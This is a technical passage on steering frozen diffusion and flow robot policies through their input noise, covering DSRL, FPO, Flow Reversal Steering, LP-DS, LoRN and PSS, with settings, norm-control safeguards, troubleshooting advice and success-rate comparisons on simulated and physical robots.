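With DSRL-NA, one success at w = 1.6 also updates the estimate for w = 2.0. This comparison slightly understates DSRL-SAC, whose critic is a network, so a trial at 1.6 would shift its estimates for nearby noises too. But its estimate of where the handle noises end and the rim noises begin would be a guess. DSRL-NA finds that boundary by running the base policy on the computer, and about 26 of every 256 Gaussian noises will fall on the rim side. The drawback is that if the action critic's estimate for the rim grasp is wrong, the estimate for every noise that leads to that grasp will be wrong too.

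On RoboMimic's Square task, DSRL-SAC needed about twice as many samples as DSRL-NA. The gap was smaller on Can. Wagenmaker and colleagues tuned DSRL-SAC before comparing the two on Square, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the gap there.

DSRL-NA can also learn from data recorded without a noise policy, because its action critic needs only states, actions and rewards. Adding existing demonstrations to the buffer roughly halved the number of samples needed on Can and Square. This reduction is separate from the one due to aliasing.

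Training both an action critic and a noise critic takes a lot of computation. With the settings for Can, each round of updates runs the base policy roughly 7,700 times, with 256 runs for each of the 20 action-critic and 10 noise-critic updates. That is manageable for a small RoboMimic network but would be very slow for a VLA. Wagenmaker and colleagues used DSRL-SAC for π0 and for all their experiments on physical robots.

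### Choosing one vector for the whole chunk

Of π0's 1,600 noise entries, 32 belong to each action in the chunk. Wagenmaker and colleagues found it hard to train an actor and critic on an input this large. They had the noise policy choose a single vector u of 32 numbers and repeated it for every action in the chunk:

w = (u, u, …, u)

The critic also takes only u as input, so the learning problem is 50 times smaller. The base policy still treats each position in the chunk differently, so repeating u across the chunk doesn't repeat the same action. But it removes all variation in the noise over time. The base policy was not trained on noise like this, and using it can hurt performance.

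*Improving Robotic Generalist Policies via Flow Reversal Steering* gives some evidence that it is reasonable to repeat one noise vector across an action chunk. Noise vectors computed backwards from recorded actions varied less across a chunk than independent Gaussian draws would. Averaging them over the chunk and repeating the average still produced useful behaviour in the LIBERO benchmark. The robot in LIBERO uses only 7 of the 32 action entries, and the noise for the unused entries hardly affected the result, so the noise policy could choose 7 numbers and leave the rest random.

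When Patil and colleagues ran DSRL without repeating the noise, so that it had to choose all 1,600 entries, it failed to improve on π0 on three LIBERO tasks. Their own search for a golden ticket did improve on π0 with the full noise, and repeating the noise made its results worse. Repetition therefore excludes some good noises, but it seems worthwhile for a method that has to train a critic.

### What hardware it takes

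Wagenmaker and colleagues trained the noise policy for the physical π0 experiments on a GeForce RTX 3070, a consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory. They quote a minimum of 22.5 GB for low-rank fine-tuning of π0, which trains small matrices added to the frozen weights, and 70 GB for full fine-tuning.

The 8 GB doesn't include the memory for running π0, which ran on a remote server. π0 has 3.3 billion parameters, so its weights take about 6.6 GB at two bytes each. Someone without a server would need a second GPU or a larger one. The part that learns is much smaller, with about 500,000 parameters in another implementation for π0, described in RLinf's guide *DSRL*.

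Training can still take hours even when the base policy is small, as the 827 minutes for Can showed.

### Settings and the reasons for them

The settings that Wagenmaker and colleagues chose vary more between experiments than their general advice suggests:

| Setting | Can, simulated | WidowX pick-and-place | π0 in LIBERO | π0 on a Franka arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant | DSRL-NA | DSRL-SAC | DSRL-SAC | DSRL-SAC |
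| Layers × width | 3 × 2,048 | 3 × 1,024 | 3 × 128 | 3 × 1,024 |
| Gradient steps per update | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Number of critics | 2 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.999 | 0.99 |

Before any training, the base policy runs with ordinary random noise to fill the buffer, so the critic can learn something about good and bad outcomes before the noise policy starts to learn from it. Wagenmaker and colleagues collected 10 episodes for the single-task Franka policy, 20 for each WidowX task and 24,000 steps for Can. If the base policy succeeds 20% of the time, ten episodes have an 89% chance of including at least one success. At a 5% success rate, the chance is only 40%, so a weak base policy needs more episodes before training.

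Twenty or more gradient steps per update make sense because robot time is scarcer than computation. Wagenmaker and colleagues found that this sped up learning without hurting the final result, and that it helped DSRL-NA most. Reusing data so heavily risks making the critic confidently wrong about noises it has rarely been trained on. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size, helps limit these errors. Wagenmaker and colleagues apply it to every layer of the actor and critic except the last.

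The DSRL code repository, *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, recommends starting with networks that have three layers of width 2,048, and tuning the number of gradient steps and the bound on the noise first. Much smaller networks are more common for VLAs. For example, *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) uses three layers of width 128 to steer π0.5.

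The RoboMimic and WidowX arm experiments used the same 1-or-0 reward as the cube task. For π0 in simulation, the learner got −1 at every step until it succeeded, then 0, which gave it a stronger incentive to finish quickly. Neither version gives any guidance until the robot first succeeds, because every action before then earns the same reward.

Training on a physical robot also requires judging whether each episode succeeded and putting the objects back afterwards. Success needs a precise rule, and in the WidowX pick-and-place task the rule was that at least half of the mushroom was on the cloth and the gripper had let go. Training takes many resets, since the WidowX tasks took 100 to 150 episodes each and the two physical π0 tasks took 80 and 65.

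### A noise policy that is itself a flow

A Gaussian noise policy has a single peak, so it can't cleanly split its samples between two separate regions of good noise. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Policies for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a second, smaller flow model as the noise policy. Its method, flow policy optimization (FPO), trains this model to generate the input noise for a frozen π0.

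FPO builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO asks how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to make a recorded choice, and clips that ratio so that no single update changes the policy too much. For a flow, computing the ratio exactly means solving a differential equation for every sample, which is too slow. Lyu and colleagues use the flow's training loss instead. When the robot acts on a noise w, they record the old policy's flow-matching loss for w, and during the update they compute the new policy's loss for the same w. If the loss has gone down by Δ, they assume that w has become more likely. They standardize these changes within the batch and convert them to a substitute for the ratio:

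ρ = exp(β·(Δ − mean of Δ) / standard deviation of Δ)

Suppose three noises have Δ values of 0.10, 0.02 and −0.06. With β = 0.1, their ratios are about 1.13, 1.00 and 0.88. The ratios would be exactly the same if all three Δ values were a hundred times smaller. So ρ ranks the noises by how much the policy has moved towards them, but doesn't measure the size of the move, and clipping ρ may not limit the size of an update as it does in ordinary PPO. The paper also mentions blocking gradients through ρ. Taken literally, that leaves the printed actor loss with no gradient to train the policy, so code would be a better basis than the paper for reproducing FPO.

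The ablations still suggest that the update rule matters. On one LIBERO task, full FPO reached 78.5% success. Success fell to 32.4% when a SAC-style update on noise replaced FPO's ratio, to 45.1% without clipping, and to 71.2% with one critic instead of several. Lyu and colleagues kept all other settings fixed and did not include DSRL among their baselines, so the 32.4% is not a fair estimate of what a tuned DSRL-SAC would achieve.

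### Recovering good noises from known actions

Sometimes a person already knows roughly what the robot should do. Flow Reversal Steering (FRS) turns that knowledge into noise by running the flow backwards. It starts from a reference action at τ = 1 and takes the Euler steps in reverse:

x(τ − δ) = x(τ) − δ·v(x(τ), τ, s)

At τ = 0 this gives a noise vector. Running the base policy forwards from that vector produces an action close to the reference but not identical, because finite steps introduce error in both directions.

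The error is useful because it pulls an unusual action towards what the base policy normally does, and the pull is stronger with fewer steps. Suppose a policy's demonstrated sideways movements average 0 cm with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, and the reference movement is 1 cm. With the exact velocity field and ten steps each way, the reversal gives a noise of 1.72, which the forward run turns into a movement of 0.74 cm. With two steps each way, the resulting movement is only 0.16 cm. *Improving Robotic Generalist Policies via Flow Reversal Steering* describes the same trade-off and uses ten steps.

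The reference can therefore be very crude. In the physical experiments, an operator pressed a key to choose a direction, and software converted it into a straight movement. Such movements would rarely complete a task if executed directly, but after the round trip they looked more like the VLA's own actions, with the gripper dipping towards an object or lifting one it already held. A vision-language model, which reads images and text, could also choose the directions. Either the operator or this model could hand control back to the base policy for precise work such as grasping.

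Diffusion steering via behavioural cloning (DSBC) saves the state s and the recovered noise ŵ at each decision, then trains a noise policy on these examples by supervised learning, maximizing the average of ln μ(ŵ | s). It needs no critic and uses reward only to select successful episodes. Training also doesn't require the VLA to be in memory, so it takes under a minute and about 1 GB of memory. On a physical robot, training on ten successful episodes per task raised average success across six tasks by 60 percentage points. An ordinary policy trained to imitate the actions from the same episodes failed completely. The noise policy probably did better because, when it makes a mistake in an unfamiliar state, the VLA still tends to turn its output into a sensible movement.

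DSBC can also use ordinary demonstrations by reversing each recorded action into a noise, but then nobody has checked on the robot that the noise leads back to a good action. Unlike DSRL, both versions need to evaluate the velocity field at intermediate points, so they need more than an interface that accepts w and returns a.

Imitation by itself stops at the quality of its examples, but it can give reinforcement learning a start. The combined method puts FRS episodes into DSRL's replay buffer and trains the noise policy to maximize

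average of Q_W(s, w) + λ·average of ln μ(ŵ | s)

where the second average covers only successful FRS episodes. On ten LIBERO tasks where π0.5 almost never succeeded, one successful episode per task was enough to make DSRL learn faster and finish higher. Finding that one success could take more than 50 attempts. In this experiment λ halved after each success during practice, so the example mattered less as the robot found its own solutions.

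*UniSteer* also combines reversed human actions with reinforcement learning on noise. *OGPO* includes a version of DSRL that imitates noises from its own successes. It also has the noise policy propose several noises for each decision and uses the one the critic rates highest.

### When training goes wrong

The most informative warning sign is a critic whose estimates exceed the highest possible return. If the reward is 1 for success at the end of an episode, no true value is above 1. If it is −1 per step, none is above 0. SAC's bonus for randomness can push estimates slightly over these limits, but a large or growing excess means the critic is overestimating. The noise policy then learns to pick noise that the critic overrates, and its success rate may fall below the base policy's.

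Patil and colleagues blame this for DSRL's failure on the full noise of π0. As the number of noise entries grows, the robot's experience covers a smaller share of the possible noises, and the actor drifts towards noises whose value the critic overestimates. They found that DSRL needed both repeated noise and ten critics to work on π0. Patil and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but Wagenmaker and colleagues also used both measures for π0 in simulation. Averaging ten critics helps because their errors partly cancel. On the physical robot, which used chunks of 10 actions instead of 50, two critics were enough.

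A wrong network size is harder to diagnose. On one LIBERO task with π0, Patil and colleagues beat the published results using two layers of width 64, while two layers of width 512 failed. This contradicts the advice to use large networks, which came mostly from work with small policies that read exact object positions. For a VLA, it is safer to start at width 64 or 128 and try both smaller and larger networks before concluding that the policy can't be steered.

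If the critic's loss is close to zero but the success rate stays flat, the replay buffer may contain no successes. If so, the critic has correctly learned that nothing earns a reward, and more gradient steps won't help. The robot needs an easier starting position, a reward for partial progress, or a few guided episodes from FRS.

RLinf recommends logging the noise policy's entropy and the temperature α. If entropy collapses early, the policy has settled on a narrow range of noises, perhaps before the critic's value estimates were accurate enough to guide it. RLinf's settings delay the actor's training until the critic has had some updates. Entropy that stays high while the success rate doesn't change suggests that the critic assigns about the same value to every noise, or that the entropy target is too high.

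The number of denoising steps is also worth checking. It made almost no difference on the Can task. But on five simulated two-armed tasks, Patil and colleagues found that DSRL with eight steps often struggled to match the base policy, and that it did better with two. They point out that small changes in noise can lead to very different actions, which makes the critic's gradient a poor guide, but they did not test whether this explains the difference.

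If none of these changes helps, a short search for a golden ticket can show whether the problem is the training or an unsuitable base policy. If the search finds a golden ticket, the problem is in how the noise policy is learning.

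## Keeping the noise in the range the policy was trained on

A noise policy learns to output noise that its critic rates highly, and some of that noise may be unlike anything the base policy was trained on. In flow matching, the network is trained at τ = 0 only on Gaussian draws paired with states. If w is very different from those draws, the first predicted velocity may be wrong. The next Euler step then starts from another point unlike those in training, and the errors can build up.

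The critic can have the same weakness. In DSRL-NA, the noise critic learns from Gaussian draws, so its estimates for unusual noise are extrapolations. If it happens to overrate long noise vectors, the noise policy learns to output longer ones. *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies* calls this "norm explosion". The norm of a vector is its length:

‖w‖ = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N²)

### How long ordinary noise is

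Each entry of a standard Gaussian draw has mean 0 and variance 1, so its square averages 1. The squares of all N entries add up to N on average, so the norm is typically near √N.

The spread around it follows from the same sum. The square of one Gaussian entry has variance 2, so the sum has variance 2N and standard deviation √(2N). As a fraction of the average, N, that is √(2/N). Taking the square root of a quantity halves its small relative changes, so the relative spread of the norm is about

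½·√(2/N) = 1/√(2N)

| Noise input | Entries, N | Typical norm, √N | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small RoboMimic policy | 28 | 5.3 | 13% |
| π0 | 1,600 | 40 | 1.8% |
| Cosmos3-Edge, video | 506,880 | 712 | 0.1% |

Almost all draws for a large model therefore lie in a thin shell around zero. The probability density is highest at w = 0, but so little of the space lies near zero that a draw practically never lands there. A vector of zeros is as unlike the noise such a model was trained on as a vector with twice the typical norm.

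### How much deviation a policy tolerates

Liu and colleagues multiplied ordinary noise by a factor c, which changes its length but not its direction, and ran four frozen policies at up to 17 values of c. Cosmos3-Edge failed when c was below 0.95 or above 1.05. DreamZero-14B maintained its success rate from 0.1 to 1.2 and failed by 1.5.

The edges of these ranges are approximate. Liu and colleagues counted a value of c as tolerated if its success rate was at most one standard error below the rate at c = 1. They ran Cosmos3-Edge for 100 episodes per value on a task where it succeeds about a quarter of the time, so one standard error is roughly 4 percentage points.

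The number of entries in the noise input doesn't explain why the two models differ so much. DreamZero-14B takes 112,640 entries of video noise, whose norm naturally varies by only 0.2%, yet it still works when the norm is a tenth of its usual value. Even the 5% margin of Cosmos3-Edge is about 50 times the natural spread of its own noise norm. The tolerance has to be measured on each model.

The RoboMimic policies did best with noise shorter than usual. A likely reason is that short noise produces actions near the demonstrators' average. In the earlier gripper example, w = 0 gives exactly the average position.

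### DSRL's limit on each entry

DSRL has the simplest safeguard, which confines the noise to a box by keeping every entry of w between −b and b. Wagenmaker and colleagues found that a b between 1 and 3 generally worked when the robot learned by practising. They used 1.5 for most of the RoboMimic and locomotion tasks, 1.5 or 2 on the WidowX arm and 2.5 for π0 on the Franka arm. When the robot learned only from recorded data, with no trials to correct the critic, a b between 0.5 and 1.5 generally worked. They tuned it for each of these offline tasks, from 0.5 for moving one cube to 1.5 for moving two.

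A limit on the entries does not fix the norm. At a corner of the box every entry is either b or −b, so

‖w‖ = √(N·b²) = b·√N

which is b times the typical norm. At the centre every entry is zero, and so is the norm. With b = 2.5, the noise policy can choose any length from zero to 2.5 times the typical norm.

The box also excludes most ordinary noise. A Gaussian entry falls within ±1.5 about 87% of the time, but all 28 entries of a RoboMimic draw do so only 1.8% of the time. This seems to do little harm to small policies, given how well DSRL steers them, but it would be a serious problem for a model as sensitive as Cosmos3-Edge. Noise drawn uniformly from a box with b = 1.5 has only about 87% of the typical norm, which is already too short for that model.

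Liu and colleagues report a much more extreme mismatch. When they applied DSRL's way of producing noise to the video input of Cosmos3-Edge, the noise had 0.3% of the typical norm and the robot never succeeded. This is probably weak evidence about DSRL as published, because their controls of this kind spread 32 outputs over all 506,880 entries of the noise without rescaling it. If each output is at most 1 in magnitude, the norm can't exceed √32, or 0.8% of the typical norm, whatever the noise policy learns.

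A limit can also be so loose that it hardly restricts the noise. Simsir and Oguz ran DSRL on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with only a limit of 100 on the norm of the noise. A chunk of four actions for the runner's six joints takes 24 entries of noise, which typically have a norm of 4.9, so the limit was about 20 times the typical norm. In runs with three seeds, the noise DSRL selected grew in magnitude and its performance deteriorated.

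The two trends coincided, and the scaling test makes it plausible that the long noise caused the decline, but this isn't proof. The run also doesn't represent normal use of DSRL, because Wagenmaker and colleagues used b = 1.5 on HalfCheetah, which caps the noise norm at 7.3.

### LP-DS: penalizing the shift

Simsir and Oguz's own method, Lagrangian perturbation diffusion steering (LP-DS), keeps the random draw and adds a learned shift to it:

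w = ε + Δ(s, ε)

Here ε is a standard Gaussian draw and Δ is a small network. When Δ is zero the base policy behaves as it did before, and training starts near that point. The aim is to maximize

average of Q_W(s, ε + Δ(s, ε)), subject to average of ‖Δ(s, ε)‖² ≤ δ

To enforce the limit δ, LP-DS subtracts a penalty whose weight κ, a Lagrange multiplier, adjusts itself during training. The network Δ learns to maximize

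average of [Q_W(s, ε + Δ) − κ·(‖Δ‖² − δ)]

and each update changes the weight to

κ ← max(0, κ + η·(average of ‖Δ‖² − δ))

where η is a small step size. Suppose δ = 0.35, η = 0.1 and the squared shifts average 0.55. Then κ rises by 0.02, and it goes on rising until the shifts are small enough. If they average 0.15, κ falls by 0.02 per update, down to zero at the lowest, and Δ has more freedom to pursue reward. Nobody has to guess a fixed weight that suits the scale of the rewards.

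The squared shift is a stand-in for the KL divergence between the steered noise and the standard Gaussian. If Δ depends only on the state, the steered noise is the same Gaussian with a different centre, and the divergence is exactly ½‖Δ‖². Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Hypernetworks*, derived the general case for image generators:

D = average of [½‖Δ‖² + tr(G) − ln|det(I + G)|]

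The matrix G holds the response of each entry of Δ to each entry of ε. If the shift changes only slowly with ε, the last two terms nearly cancel and half the squared shift is a good approximation. More precisely, suppose that moving ε by some distance never moves Δ by more than L times that distance, with L below 1. Leaving out the two terms then causes an error of at most

N·(−ln(1 − L) − L), or about N·L²/2 when L is small

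For 28 entries and L = 0.1, the possible error is 0.15, almost as large as the divergence of 0.175 that a limit of δ = 0.35 is supposed to allow. The possible error also grows in proportion to N, so the guarantee is very weak for a large model, even if the actual error is smaller. When the approximation holds, limiting the divergence of the noise also limits the divergence of the actions, because, as Eyring and colleagues point out, passing two noise distributions through the same fixed generator can't increase the divergence between them.

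Anyone implementing LP-DS needs to know whether δ limits a sum or a mean. The printed formula sums the squares of all the entries, but Liu and colleagues describe the target in the released code as a mean square per entry. For 28 entries, a mean of 0.35 is a sum of 9.8, so the code's limit is 28 times looser for the same δ. A shift with a mean square of 0.35, if it doesn't depend on ε, raises the noise norm to about √1.35 ≈ 1.16 times its typical value.

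Whether steering works can depend on whether the limit applies to the sum or the mean of the shift's squared values. Liu and colleagues wrote their own adaptation of LP-DS for π0.5, with a 32-number shift repeated across the chunk. The base policy succeeded at loading a dishwasher 18.8% of the time. Limiting the sum of squares to 0.35 raised the success rate to 39.8%, while limiting the mean to 0.35 lowered it to 13.4%.

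Both versions limit only the average over states, so a squared shift of 35 in one state out of a hundred and zero in the others would satisfy a limit of 0.35. A hard bound on the entries can prevent such cases. LP-DS also uses one, set at 2.5 on Adroit, a group of tasks for a simulated human-like hand.

Simsir and Oguz tested the two safeguards on Adroit's Pen task, which involves turning a pen in the hand. With only the bound, learning was less stable and success was lower. With neither safeguard, learning was erratic and rarely led to success. They state that removing only the bound did not cause a severe drop, but their Pen comparison doesn't include that variant. The HalfCheetah run supports this claim better, since LP-DS stayed near ordinary noise there under the same loose limit of 100. The penalty also preserved more variety in the actions.

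The exact value of δ mattered little in the paper's own experiments. On four tasks, values above 0.1 generally worked, and 0.35, 0.5 and 0.66 gave similar results. The paper used 0.35 for most tasks.

### Fixing the length

A more direct solution is to leave the noise policy no choice of length. *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies* takes the actor's output l and rescales it to the typical norm:

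w = √N · l / ‖l‖

The base policy trains on noise rescaled in the same way, so both networks only work with noise of the same norm. This requires control over pretraining. For a finished model with a large noise input, rescaling only the actor's output should work nearly as well, because ordinary noise samples already have almost exactly this norm. However, the actor would still have to output every noise entry, which is impractical when there are 506,880 of them.

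### LoRN: a few numbers and a controlled norm

LoRN deals with the length and the number of outputs together. Before training, it creates a random matrix P with N rows and r columns, where the columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. P then stays fixed. At each decision the actor outputs r numbers, u, which select a direction in the full noise space:

d = P·u / ‖u‖

LoRN mixes this direction with a fresh Gaussian draw ε:

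w = √(1 − h²)·ε + h·√N·d

The strength h ranges from 0 to 1. At h = 0 the base policy gets ordinary random noise, and at h = 1 it gets noise in the actor's direction with exactly the typical norm. Liu and colleagues used r = 32 for the video noise of Cosmos3-Edge.

To see why the norm stays put, expand its square:

‖w‖² = (1 − h²)·‖ε‖² + h²·N·‖d‖² + 2h·√(1 − h²)·√N·(ε·d)

The squared norm ‖ε‖² averages N, and ‖d‖² is 1. The product ε·d averages zero because a fresh draw is as likely to point along d as against it. The average squared norm of the combined noise is therefore (1 − h²)·N + h²·N = N at any strength h. This result relies on drawing ε independently of the actor's output. The DreamZero models reuse one fixed draw of ε, so it doesn't strictly apply to them.

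Liu and colleagues tested whether the norm matters by adding the actor's direction without shrinking ε. For the same actor output and the same draw, this noise points in the same direction as LoRN's but is 1/√(1 − h²) times as long. They trained both versions on seven tasks with π0 and small diffusion policies. Addition did no harm when it raised the norm to 1.15 times the typical value. At 1.51 times, it still matched LoRN on five tasks but trailed by 26 and 27 points on the other two. At 2.29 times, it did worse than the unsteered base policy on all seven.

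It may seem unlikely that 32 random directions out of half a million would include anything useful. Suppose that, in a given state, a share p of all ordinary noise would improve on the base policy. LoRN builds P from r independent Gaussian vectors, and the actor can select any of them. Each has a probability of 1 − p of not being useful, so the probability that none is useful is (1 − p)^r. The actor can also select every combination of these vectors, so its chance of having no useful noise available is at most that. With p = 0.2 and r = 32,

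0.8³² ≈ 0.0008, or 0.08%

The bound depends strongly on the share p but not on the total number of noise entries. If only 5% of noise is useful, the bound rises to 19%.

The proof assumes full strength and treats ordinary noise as evenly distributed over the sphere of radius √N. A noise vector counts as useful if choosing it once and then returning to random noise would raise the expected reward. The average is over a fixed set of states, such as those the base policy visits, but a steered robot may reach others. Liu and colleagues have not measured p on any robot task, and they note that the bound doesn't cover how easily the actor will find the useful noise.

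Their training runs do suggest that a few directions can be enough. On a simulated task of putting a mustard bottle in a bin, Cosmos3-Edge reached 41.0% success with r = 4, 56.7% with 16 and 58.3% with 32. Raising r to 256 brought no consistent gain on any of four tasks. Several random matrices worked, but each actor depended on the one it was trained with. When Liu and colleagues replaced P after training, success with the mustard bottle fell from 57.9% to 29.2% with one replacement and 35.8% with another. The checkpoint therefore needs to include the matrix as well as the actor.

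### PSS: leaving most of the noise alone

Liu and colleagues also discuss a sensitivity-based method called PSS, which their bibliography identifies as Principal Steering Subspaces, by Ni and colleagues. It uses the probe described earlier, which finds the noise directions that move the actions most. The actor controls only the k most sensitive directions, and the computer fills the rest with fresh Gaussian noise at every decision:

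w = V·z + V′·ε

The columns of V are the k sensitive directions, those of V′ are all the others, and z is the actor's output. If z were a standard Gaussian draw, w would be exactly standard Gaussian too. A trained actor doesn't output such draws, and Ni and colleagues don't claim that all the resulting noise resembles the training noise.

Controlling fewer directions limits how far the norm can move. With 28 entries, k = 8 and a bound of 1.5 on each actor output, the random part contributes 20 to the squared norm on average and the actor contributes between 0 and 18. The norm therefore stays between about 0.85 and 1.16 times the typical value. If the actor controlled all 28 entries under the same bound, the norm could range from 0 to 1.5 times the typical value.

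Ni and colleagues trained both versions on RoboMimic. With diffusion policies, controlling eight directions instead of all the noise raised the final success rate from 83.1% to 88.4% on Can and from 71.6% to 87.8% on Square, while both versions reached 98.1% on Lift. The gains were larger with flow policies, where success rose from 77.3% to 99.9% on Lift and from 30.2% to 91.4% on Can. On Can, the run that controlled all the noise improved at first and then deteriorated.

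These are single training runs, and a smaller norm range may not be the cause. Ni and colleagues suggest that fewer inputs make the critic's task easier, but they didn't test that either. The number of directions also needs tuning. On Square with a diffusion policy, success was 71.4% with four directions, 83.8% with eight and 12.9% with 16, although the run with 16 had been competitive before it collapsed.

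On a humanoid robot, the same method raised a frozen VLA's success at putting a screwdriver on a plate from 2 in 10 to 6 in 10. Ni and colleagues did not try full control of the noise on the robot, so the result shows the method can work on hardware but not that it beats DSRL.

### Comparing the rules on a sensitive model

Cosmos3-Edge is a demanding test because it tolerates so little change in norm. Liu and colleagues trained several steering rules on its video noise, all with 32 actor outputs and the same kind of random matrix. The figures are average success rates over three training seeds, each with 240 evaluation episodes:

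| Steering rule | Norm relative to √N | Mustard bottle in bin | Marker in mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | about 1 | 25.8% | 3.3% |
| LoRN, strength up to 0.3 | about 1 | 26.5% | 6.2% |
| Addition, strength up to 0.3 | 1.05 | 22.8% | 3.2% |
| LoRN, strength up to 0.9 | about 1 | 46.4% | 36.9% |
| Addition, strength up to 0.9 | 1.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Actor output only, scaled once before training | drifts | 0% | 0% |
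| LP-DS adaptation, tighter limit | 1.03 | 25.4% | 4.7% |
| LP-DS adaptation, looser limit | 1.05 | 20.7% | 1.4% |
| Control related to PSS | about 1 | 25.2% | 4.0% |

The two rows with a strength of up to 0.9 are the most informative, since their rules differ only in whether they preserve the norm. Scaling the actor's output once to the right norm before training isn't enough either, because the output grows or shrinks as the actor learns. Preserving the norm achieves little by itself. At a strength of 0.3, the actor supplies only 9% of the squared norm, and LoRN barely improves on the base policy.

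The LP-DS rows come from Liu and colleagues' own adaptation, whose shift Δ depends on the observation but not on the random draw ε. Such a shift lengthens the noise on average. To stay within 1.05 times the typical norm, it can be at most 0.32·√N long, which leaves little room for steering. In the original formula, Δ also takes ε as input, so unlike the adaptation, it could in principle cancel part of the random noise to make room.

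The control related to PSS is even further from the published method. It uses random directions instead of the most sensitive ones, and fixes the strength at √(32/506,880), or about 0.008. The actor then supplies only 0.006% of the squared norm, and in random directions, so the lack of effect is unsurprising and isn't evidence against PSS. A fair test on this model would be infeasible because the probe needs too many runs.

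The choice of rule matters much less on small policies. Liu and colleagues ran the released LP-DS code on three RoboMimic tasks, and its final success rate was within a percentage point of LoRN's.

### Repeated noise has the right length but the wrong pattern

Noise can match a Gaussian draw in average squared norm and still differ from it in other ways. DSRL can repeat one vector of 32 numbers across all 50 steps of π0's action chunk. If those numbers are Gaussian, the squared norm averages 50 × 32 = 1,600, the same as for independent Gaussian noise, but the noise in π0's training practically never consisted of 50 identical vectors.

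Liu and colleagues measured the effect before any learning. Repeating the noise cut π0's success from 29% to 5% on a LIBERO task with a box of cream cheese, and from 71% to 22% on a task in which two simulated arms pass a cube. A version of LoRN with a repeated pattern did about as badly at full strength, with 4% and 24%, although its noise had exactly the typical norm. Mixing in random noise at a strength of 0.5 raised success to 20% and 62%. When LoRN used a random matrix without repetition, success stayed near the base policy's even at full strength, at 28.6% and 69%.

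Repeated patterns can perform well after training even if they start poorly. After training at a strength of 0.5, they beat random patterns of the same rank by 21 points on the cream cheese task and 18 on the cube task. At full strength, they led by one point on the cream cheese task and six on the cube task. Liu and colleagues think a shared pattern across the chunk may make learning easier.

On a physical robot, the early failures still take time and require resets. Filling the replay buffer beforehand with data collected using ordinary noise doesn't prevent them, because performance drops when the noise policy takes over.

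### Choosing a limit and watching it

The scaling test is a good first step because it needs no training. It runs the base policy from the same starting states with its noise multiplied by, say, 0.5, 0.8, 0.95, 1, 1.05, 1.2 and 1.5. With 50 episodes per value, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 7 points, so the test can reliably detect only large drops. If that many episodes are impractical on a physical robot, one can first compare the action chunks at recorded observations and rule out any scale that produces jerky or extreme movements.

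If the policy is small and tolerates a wide range of noise, DSRL's box is the easiest choice, and b = 1.5 is a sensible starting value. A larger b is worth trying if many noise entries are at the limit while the success rate is flat and the critic's estimates look sound. A smaller b is worth trying if the success rate falls as the noise vector gets longer. For learning from recorded data alone, a value nearer 0.5 or 1 is a better starting point.

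For a VLA such as π0, repeated noise with b between 1 and 2.5 has the best record on physical robots, but the untrained noise policy's success is worth measuring before the first update. If it is far below the base policy's and early failures would be harmful, LoRN with a random matrix is a safer start. For a world-action model or any policy with a narrow tolerance, a rule that controls the norm directly is a better choice, provided its strength is high enough to have an effect.

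During training, it helps to record ‖w‖/√N for every decision, including the largest and smallest values, because an average can hide a few extreme states. With LP-DS, the squared shift and the multiplier κ are also worth recording. If κ keeps rising while the shifts stay above δ, the penalty is still too weak to bring them down to δ, and a larger step size η may help.

If the ratio drifts out of the tolerated range and success falls, you can tighten the limit and resume from an earlier checkpoint. Old transitions are worth clearing from the buffer only if they came from a different noise rule, because failures with extreme noise are useful examples for the critic. If success falls while the ratio stays in range, the next thing to check is whether the noise has become far more uniform across the actions in a chunk than the noise that worked earlier. If that looks normal too, the critic is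 the more likely cause.

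## How well steering works compared with changing the policy

A trained noise policy usually outperforms its base policy. Whether it also outperforms retraining or correcting the base policy depends mainly on whether the base policy already sometimes produces good actions.

### Simulated tasks

Wagenmaker and colleagues compared DSRL with five other ways to train diffusion policies by reinforcement learning. They used four RoboMimic tasks and three in which a simulated robot learns to hop, walk or run. Three of the other methods (DPPO, IDQL and DQL) adapt a pretrained policy, and two (DIPO and QSM) learn from scratch. On average over five seeds, DSRL came close to the best possible result on every task, using at least 5 to 10 times fewer samples than the other methods.

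Part of this advantage probably comes from reusing data. DPPO (diffusion policy policy optimization) updates the base policy's weights with PPO, which learns only from episodes the current policy has just collected, while DSRL also reuses older episodes. But IDQL and DQL also learn a critic from stored data, so reuse can't explain the whole gap. The choice of settings may also have helped DSRL a little, because Wagenmaker and colleagues chose its settings for each task but ran the other methods with settings DPPO's developers had published.

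Even with this advantage, DSRL can need a lot of data. On Transport, a task for two robot arms, it first collected 320,000 steps with ordinary random noise, 13 times as many as on Can.

The results with π0 are more striking because the task was new to the policy. Wagenmaker and colleagues took a π0 checkpoint fine-tuned on 40 LIBERO tasks and tested it on a task outside that set, putting a box of cream cheese on a tray. DSRL raised success from about 20% to about 100% with some 10,000 online samples. Two other methods that leave π0 frozen and work on its finished actions did not improve it significantly. RESIP adds a learned correction to the actions, and V-GPS uses a value function to guide the choice of action.

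Simsir and Oguz compared LP-DS, which penalizes large shifts in the noise, with DSRL, DPPO, IDQL and DQL, using six seeds and giving every method the same amount of practice. LP-DS did best on most of the RoboMimic, locomotion and Adroit tasks. On Walker2D, its return reached about 5,000, compared with about 4,000 for the next-best method. The Adroit comparison is less controlled because the steering methods started from a flow policy, while the fine-tuning methods started from diffusion policies of similar size and initial performance.

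The fine-tuning methods in both comparisons date from 2022 to 2024. Steering beat those methods, but the results don't show how it compares with newer ways of changing the weights.

### Physical robots

Evidence from physical robots is much thinner. The last column of this table gives the probability of a gap at least this large if steering had made no difference, from a two-sided Fisher's exact test:

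| Method and task | Base policy | Steered policy | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSRL, cube into bowl | 2/10 | 9/10 | 0.5% |
| DSRL on π0, turn on a toaster | 5/20 | 18/20 | under 0.01% |
| DSRL on π0, spoon onto plate | 15/20 | 19/20 | 18% |
| LP-DS, pick and place a cube | 18/40 | 33/40 | 0.1% |
| LP-DS, hang a mug | 11/20 | 17/20 | 8% |
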